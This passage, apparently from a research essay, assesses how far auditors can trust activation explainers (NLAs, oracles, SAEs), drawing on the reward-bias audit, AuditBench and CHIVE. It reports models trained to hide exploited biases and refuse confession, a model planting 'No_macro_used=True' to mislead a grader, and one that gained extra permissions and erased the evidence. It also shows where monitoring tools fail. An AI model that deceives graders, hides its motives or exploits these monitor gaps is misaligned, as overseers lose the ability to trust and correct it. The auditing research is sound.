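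Auditors could use the idea without training a MAEM. They would write pairs of short passages in which an AI system reads strange emails. In one version, it concludes that it is being tested, and in the other, it finds the emails odd but believes they are real. They would run the target on both and see which version produces activations closer to those from the blackmail transcript. They would need many differently worded pairs, because with only one pair the difference could come from a single word such as "test".

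### An order of checks for one suspicious claim

The checks differ in cost, and several of them share the same weaknesses. Repetition across tokens and agreement between samples both use the same explainer, for example, so a claim that passes both has gained little over a claim that passes one. For the blackmail reading, a sensible order would start with cheap checks that can end the inquiry:

1. Write the claim so that some result would count against it. Here it could be that the target took the scenario for a test and not for an attack by a hostile user. If no result could count against the claim, drop it.
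2. Look up everything in the reading that concerns the text. Mistakes about Kyle or the emails lower confidence in the whole reading, but accurate details are not evidence for the claim about suspicion.
3. Run the explainer on transcripts where the claim should be false, including staged-looking ones, and on the original question or prompt with activations from other inputs. If the claim is about as common there, stop.
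4. Take 10 to 20 samples at the same token and a few at its neighbors. A claim that appears only once may still be true, but it needs stronger support from the remaining checks.
5. Have an oracle score the claim against its closest rivals, in varying order, and compare the margins with those for the transcripts in step 3.
6. Replace the claim with a rival in the NLA's description, and rebuild the activation from both versions with a reconstructor that did not train with the verbalizer. Then run the target on matched passages that express the claim and the rival.
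7. Apply a probe trained on other scenarios, with labels that the explainer never saw.
8. If the claim has survived, change the target's reasons for suspicion and test a prediction about its behavior. This step costs the most, and it is the only one that can show whether the suspicion had anything to do with the decision not to blackmail Kyle.

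## Whether readings help an auditor and what uses they support

An accurate reading is of little use to an auditor who would have reached the same conclusion from the transcript. Psychologists say a new test has incremental validity if it improves predictions that already draw on other information, such as school grades or an interview. To measure this for an explainer, researchers can give some auditors only the transcript, give others the readings as well, and compare how often each group is right.

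Whether a reading helps an auditor is a separate question from where its content came from. A reading that only repeats the text may help an auditor who overlooked something in it, while privileged information may be irrelevant to the auditor's question.

### The reward-bias audit

The best evidence for NLAs comes from the version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that exploits supposed biases in reward models. Its creators first trained it on documents about an invented Oxford paper listing 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share, such as one for recipes with chocolate. Further training taught it to act on 47 of these preferences and hide that it was doing so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 investigate this model with different sets of tools. To succeed, the agent had to establish that the model knew of these biases as a documented phenomenon, not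 just list its odd habits.

Without access to the training data, agents with an NLA succeeded in 12 to 15 percent of runs, according to Anthropic's summary. Agents without one succeeded in less than 3 percent, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical successful run, the agent asked for a recipe, noticed the chocolate, and found the phrase "known reward model biases" or a similar one in the NLA's descriptions.

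The NLA's benefit depended on what else the agents could use. When agents could search the documents from the first stage, they often looked up "reward model" and found the Oxford paper almost immediately, and the NLA did not help. When they could search all the training data, they looked mainly at the later stages, and the NLA helped. It did not significantly increase the number of individual biases they found in any setting.

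Fraser-Taliente and colleagues extended an earlier grading rubric to credit evidence from the model's internals, so an agent could succeed largely by citing the NLA. The cited evidence was correct here, but running the same agents on a model without the hidden motive would show how often they report one that isn't there. The NLA is a copy of the altered model, so it may also have drawn on its own weights, but the finding is no less useful to the auditor.

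### AuditBench

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, tested other tools on many more models, 56 in all. Each was a copy of Llama 3.3 70B trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions or inventing citations about AI safety. Some copies learned the behavior from example conversations and others from documents describing it. The researchers then trained each copy not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger method.

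An agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and submitted ten guesses per run. A run counted as a success if any guess was right. With ordinary conversation alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5 percent of runs. This rose to 58.0 percent with the best tool, which had another language model write varied openings for the target to continue as plain text. The benchmark included activation oracles, SAEs, the logit lens and two kinds of steering, but not NLAs. The table shows the average effect of these five tools.

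| How the target learned its behavior | Training against confession | Average change in success rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Weaker | +6.7 |
| Conversations | Weaker | About 0 |
| Documents | Stronger | −3.5 |
| Conversations | Stronger | −3.8 |

The averages understate the value of oracles because they include one kind of steering that made results worse throughout. Oracles were one of the two strongest of the five tools and beat ordinary conversation on 8 of the 14 behaviors. One model had been trained on documents to be skeptical of AI regulation and had received the weaker training against confession. On this model, the agent succeeded in 14 of 16 runs with an oracle and in 1 without any extra tool, but it succeeded in 15 with each of two methods that used no activations.

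Sheshadri and colleagues also found that a tool could produce relevant evidence without helping the agent. One model had a habit of writing code that returns the expected test answers. Its SAE features pointed to the format of competitive programming problems, which was closely related to the habit, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and missed it. An explainer's score on known-answer tests is therefore not enough to predict how much it will help in an audit.

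### CHIVE

The next test uses behaviors that nobody planted. For *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) built a pipeline called CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits) that finds surprising responses, mostly to real user prompts, and investigates their causes. All four researchers had helped develop activation oracles, and three had worked on NLAs, so they had no obvious reason to want these tools to fail.

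In one case, Gemma-3-27B had to explain code containing a function that takes parameters named "max" and "min" and returns a random number. With the values 10 and 2, the function returns numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma usually gave the range as 2 to 9. It made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 responses, but in only one of 30 when the researchers renamed the parameters "a" and "b".

The pipeline has four steps:

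1. The target model answers each prompt 30 times.
2. Claude Opus 4.6 looks for an unexpected behavior that occurs in at least 30 percent of the responses, and writes a yes-or-no question to detect it. This question stays the same for the rest of the investigation.
3. An Opus agent runs about 10 to 15 experiments. Each one edits the prompt, collects 30 new responses and measures the change in how often the behavior occurs.
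4. A judge scores how well the experiments support the agent's explanation, and the researchers keep investigations that average at least 8 out of 10.

Each investigation yields up to two true and two false claims, all stating that a particular edit would change the behavior's frequency by at least 30 percentage points. If $p_0$ is the original frequency and $p_1$ the frequency after the edit, the label is:

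$$\text{label} = \begin{cases} \text{true} & \text{if } |p_1 - p_0| \ge 0.50 \\ \text{false} & \text{if } |p_1 - p_0| \le 0.15 \end{cases}$$

The researchers discard results that fall in between. The labels depend on measured changes and not on the agent's explanation, which may be partly wrong. The false claims are plausible because they come from hypotheses the agent considered worth testing. A language model that hasn't seen the outcome describes each edit, so the wording can't reveal the answer. Further filters remove claims with vague causes, edits whose effects don't reproduce, and edits that change several things at once. This leaves 1,294 claims about Gemma-3-27B and 1,497 about Qwen3-8B.

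A predictor agent, Claude Opus 4.8 in the main experiment, read a transcript and a claim and estimated the probability that the claim was true. Other versions could also use one tool up to five times. With an oracle, the agent chose part of the transcript and asked a question about the activations there. An NLA returned descriptions of the activations at up to 32 tokens per call, and an SAE returned the 15 most active features at each of up to 32 tokens. The agents couldn't edit the prompt or the activations, because that would have amounted to running the experiment.

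The table shows how well three different predictors ranked the claims about Gemma, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Information available | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Transcript and oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| Transcript and NLA | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| Transcript and SAE | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

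No tool helped any predictor, and the NLA and SAE made Gemini's predictions considerably worse. The tools didn't help on Qwen3-8B either. Varying the number of calls or tokens changed Opus's score by between −0.012 and +0.004, and all these differences were compatible with zero. Having Claude Fable 5 optimize the prompts and settings overnight made no difference. The transcript-only score left room for improvement. In a version where Qwen3-8B reasoned before answering, the transcript-only predictor scored 0.78 on claims selected because it was unsure about them, and the tools still didn't help.

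The readings did affect the predictors' answers. The NLA changed Opus's answer on 16 percent of the true claims and 10 percent of the false ones, mostly toward "no effect". Accuracy fell from 73 to 63 percent on true claims and rose from 74 to 81 percent on false ones. The readings made Opus less likely to accept any claim, but no better at distinguishing true claims from false ones.

Karvonen and colleagues examined the NLA descriptions for 479 claims whose edit changed Gemma's behavior. The descriptions almost always mentioned both the feature the edit targeted and the behavior, but they stated that one caused the other for only three claims, or 0.6 percent. When the researchers searched the descriptions of every token, not just those the predictor had chosen, the share rose to 1.2 percent.

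Less explicit clues appeared for 47 percent of the true claims and 30 percent of the false ones. Ranking the claims by these clues alone gave a score of 0.60, compared with 0.77 for the transcript-only predictor. Adding the clues to the predictor's estimates improved the score by only 0.001, because the transcript already contained much the same information.

Some readings were misleading. A user asked what goals streamers set on Twitch, a live-video site, and Gemma looked up the channel "xqc". The name appeared in the prompt only as a default value for an unrelated tool. The NLA's descriptions mentioned examples of famous streamers, and xqc is one, so the predictor concluded that changing the default wouldn't matter. But changing it stopped Gemma from looking up xqc. The descriptions may have accurately described what Gemma associated with the name, but they led the predictor to the wrong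 cause.

### Why the results conflict

Planted behaviors may be easier to find because they introduce something that doesn't belong in the transcript. A request for an omelette recipe has nothing to do with reward models, so a reading that mentions them stands out. The cause of a natural behavior is usually an ordinary part of the prompt, such as a parameter name, so a reading that mentions it doesn't stand out. Narrow fine-tuning can also leave unusually readable traces. But planting can't be the whole explanation. AuditBench's behaviors were all planted too, yet its tools for reading and steering activations helped on only some of the models.

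The tasks also differed. The auditors in the reward-bias study and AuditBench had to come up with an explanation, so a tool could help by naming the right concept. Every CHIVE claim already names a possible cause, so the predictor only has to judge whether that cause has an effect. This difference fits the results better, because NLA descriptions often name concepts but almost never state what effect a concept has.

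Even so, naming a concept helps only if the auditor wouldn't have thought of it. Karvonen and colleagues took four case studies from the NLA paper and described each behavior, without its cause, to two Claude models whose training data predated the paper. In one case, Opus 4.6 kept giving an answer such as 48 although its own calculations yielded 24, reportedly because it had memorized the problem with a wrong answer. Each model listed five possible causes for each behavior, and repeated this ten times. The reported cause was among the first three guesses all ten times in six of the eight combinations of model and case, and the lowest rate was six times out of ten.

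This is only suggestive, because the people who wrote the descriptions knew the causes and could have hinted at them unintentionally. An auditor given three guesses also still has to find out which is right. In the reward-bias audit, agents without an NLA rarely found the hidden motive, so the readings evidently gave the other agents something that guessing did not. Still, a test of NLAs as a source of hypotheses should compare them with a language model that guesses without readings.

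A third possibility is that activations contain little information about what would change a model's behavior. The hint test by Bazzani and Mossing supports this, since neither longer training nor better NLA designs helped a judge tell whether a misleading mark had caused Qwen3-8B's wrong answer. Qwen answered each question five times with the mark and five times without it, and the researchers dropped questions where fewer than four answers agreed. The judge saw 48 other descriptions labelled with the correct verdict, so it could learn which wording is informative. The test measures what the descriptions reveal on their own, not what they add to the transcript.

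Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on about 24,000 CHIVE claims about Qwen, then repeated this with claims about Llama. Neither model predicted its own behavior better than the other model did, although it had access to its own internal state. Li, Guo and colleagues had found an advantage in self-prediction with the same two models, but only for predicting the effect of hints. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the advantage may be fragile, or may appear only after more training on such varied behaviors.

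A more direct test would be to train a classifier on the target's activations, using CHIVE's labels, and compare it with a text-only model trained on the same claims. If the classifier did better, the activations would contain information that the explainers fail to report. If it did no better, the information might still be in the target's weights or in how its parts interact.

### Matching the evidence to the use

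**Suggesting hypotheses** requires the least evidence, because an auditor can test a wrong suggestion and discard it, though this takes time. In AuditBench, agents that read summaries from another auditing tool questioned the target about a third as often as agents without the tool, and half of the agents with the tool used their questions to test ideas from the summaries.

An auditor can also often test a hypothesis cheaply. A full CHIVE investigation costs about two dollars in model fees, so there is little reason to rely on a reading when editing the prompt would answer the question. Auditors need readings most when no clean edit exists, for example when they want to know whether unspoken suspicion led a model to decline to blackmail someone. Karvonen and colleagues consider their result a bad sign for such cases.

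**Comparing conditions** works even with an inaccurate explainer if its error rates stay the same. The difference in flagged rates is then:

$$\text{flagged difference} = (\text{sensitivity} - \text{false-positive rate}) \times \text{true difference}$$

Suppose an explainer flags 65 percent of transcripts in which the model suspects a test and 10 percent of the others. If suspicion rises from 10 to 30 percent of transcripts, the flagged rate rises from 15.5 to 26.5 percent, which reveals the change but understates it by 9 points. But if staged-looking text raises the false-positive rate from 10 to 20 percent, the flagged rate can rise by up to 10 points without any change in suspicion. This possible shift in false positives is the main weakness of comparisons between evaluations and ordinary conversations, including those in the test-awareness study of Opus 4.6.

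**Flagging individual cases** is harder when what the auditor is looking for is rare. Suppose an auditor runs the same explainer on 10,000 transcripts, and the model hides a suspicion in 1 percent of them.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden suspicion | 65 | 35 | 100 |
| No hidden suspicion | 990 | 8,910 | 9,900 |
| Total | 1,055 | 8,945 | 10,000 |

With a prevalence of $p$, a sensitivity of $s$ and a false-positive rate of $f$, the share of flags that are correct is:

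$$\frac{sp}{sp + f(1-p)} = \frac{0.65 \times 0.01}{0.65 \times 0.01 + 0.10 \times 0.99} \approx 0.06$$

Only about 6 percent of the flags are correct, but they still help an auditor decide what to read. An auditor who read all 1,055 flagged transcripts would find 65 hidden suspicions, compared with about 11 in the same number of transcripts chosen at random. For half the flags to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to be below 0.7 percent. The auditor could also apply a second check with the same error rates to the flagged transcripts. If the two checks made their mistakes independently, 42 correct flags and 99 false ones would remain, so 30 percent would be correct.

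Describing 50 tokens in each of these transcripts, at about 500 tokens per description, would also require generating 250 million tokens. Anthropic considers NLAs impractical for large-scale monitoring during training.

**Supporting a release decision** requires the most evidence. In the example, 0.4 percent of the unflagged transcripts contain a hidden suspicion, so a lack of flags doesn't rule out hidden suspicion in the model. The decision also depends on how the model would behave if it weren't suspicious, which neither number measures. A worrying reading can justify more testing before release, since a false alarm would only cause some delay. Releasing a model because its readings look harmless requires much stronger evidence.

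### Readings in Anthropic's system cards

Anthropic publishes a system card with each major model, describing its tests before release. The NLA findings from these audits vary in how much other evidence supports them. For Opus 4.6, investigators traced its unexpected language switches to faulty training data, which strongly supports the explanation they had drawn from the readings.

Two cases from the audit of Claude Mythos Preview are less complete. In one, the model was supposed to complete a task without macros but used one and put the line "No_macro_used=True" in its script. The NLA's descriptions presented the line as a way to mislead a grader. In the other, which Bazzani and Mossing recount, an early version exploited a weakness to gain extra permissions and then removed the evidence. The descriptions presented the cleanup as an attempt to avoid detection. In both cases, the readings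 add only the motive, because the transcript already shows misconduct that would concern an auditor.

The audit of Opus 4.8 relied more heavily on readings. Bazzani and Mossing report that investigators used NLAs to find cases where the model appeared to reason about a grader, although neither the prompt nor the output mentioned grading. Such a reading can't be confirmed from the text, so it needs support from tests that change the model's reasons to expect a grader. Karvonen and colleagues note that the system cards for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Mythos 5 also describe using interpretability tools on questions without known answers, and that the cards mostly use hedged language about how far to trust the tools.

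For the Mythos 5.2 system card, an investigator with interpretability tools reviewed transcripts from an automated audit, and a judge scored each one from 1 to 10 for awareness of being tested. A score of 6 or more means that the internal evidence connects this awareness to something the model chose to do. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43 percent of transcripts, up from 36 percent for Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the card gives little or no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behavior.

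The objection is serious because the scoring depends on a causal judgment. In CHIVE, causes almost never appeared in the readings, and predictors who had to infer them did no better with the readings than without. The Mythos 5.2 investigator may do better, but someone would need to test it on transcripts where the cause is known. Suppressing the awareness and checking whether the behavior changes is a better way to measure the effect. Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview has a section on inhibiting the model's internal representations of evaluation awareness.

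These findings are only part of the case for releasing a model. The Anthropic *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low and refers to the company's August risk report for the reasons. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) uses the alignment assessment as one of four arguments that severe, pervasive misalignment is unlikely to have gone unnoticed. Two of the other arguments draw on experience with earlier models and with deliberately adversarial training. The report also lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes.

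### When to validate again

In any audit, the evidence for an explainer may no longer apply. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues usually train their NLAs on early versions of a Claude model, so auditors may use them to read a later version. They report that NLAs transfer well between differently fine-tuned versions, but did not study this carefully.

| What has changed | What to check |
|---|---|
| The target has had more training | Error rates on a fixed set of known cases, and reconstruction on new activations |
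| The target is a new model | All known-answer tests, after confirming that they suit the new model |
| The layer or token position | Whether the explainer can detect the property there |
| The explainer comes from a new training run or checkpoint | Repeatability and error rates, even if its FVE is the same |
| The transcripts are of a new kind | False positives on harmless transcripts of that kind |

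Researchers may need different tests for a new target model, not just a repeat of the existing ones. Bazzani and Mossing's tests of author attributes suit Qwen3-8B because it reports these attributes poorly. Claude Opus 4.8 reports them much better, so the same tests would provide little evidence about an NLA for Opus. The hint test works for any model that sometimes follows misleading hints, and the fabrication test works for any model that sometimes invents results in the test's scenarios.

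A new layer needs its own evidence, since NLAs in the reward-bias study mentioned reward-model bias at one layer but not at a later one. Another checkpoint from the same training run may also need its own evidence. Mentions of reward-model bias generally increased during NLA training but spiked about halfway through, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues don't know why.

Skipping these checks can make one model look safer than another. Suppose two versions of a model both suspect they are being tested in 20 percent of transcripts. If the explainer's sensitivity is 65 percent on the first version but 40 percent on the second, and its false positive rate is 10 percent on both, the share of transcripts it flags drops from 21 to 16 percent, which an auditor could mistake for a decline in suspicion.
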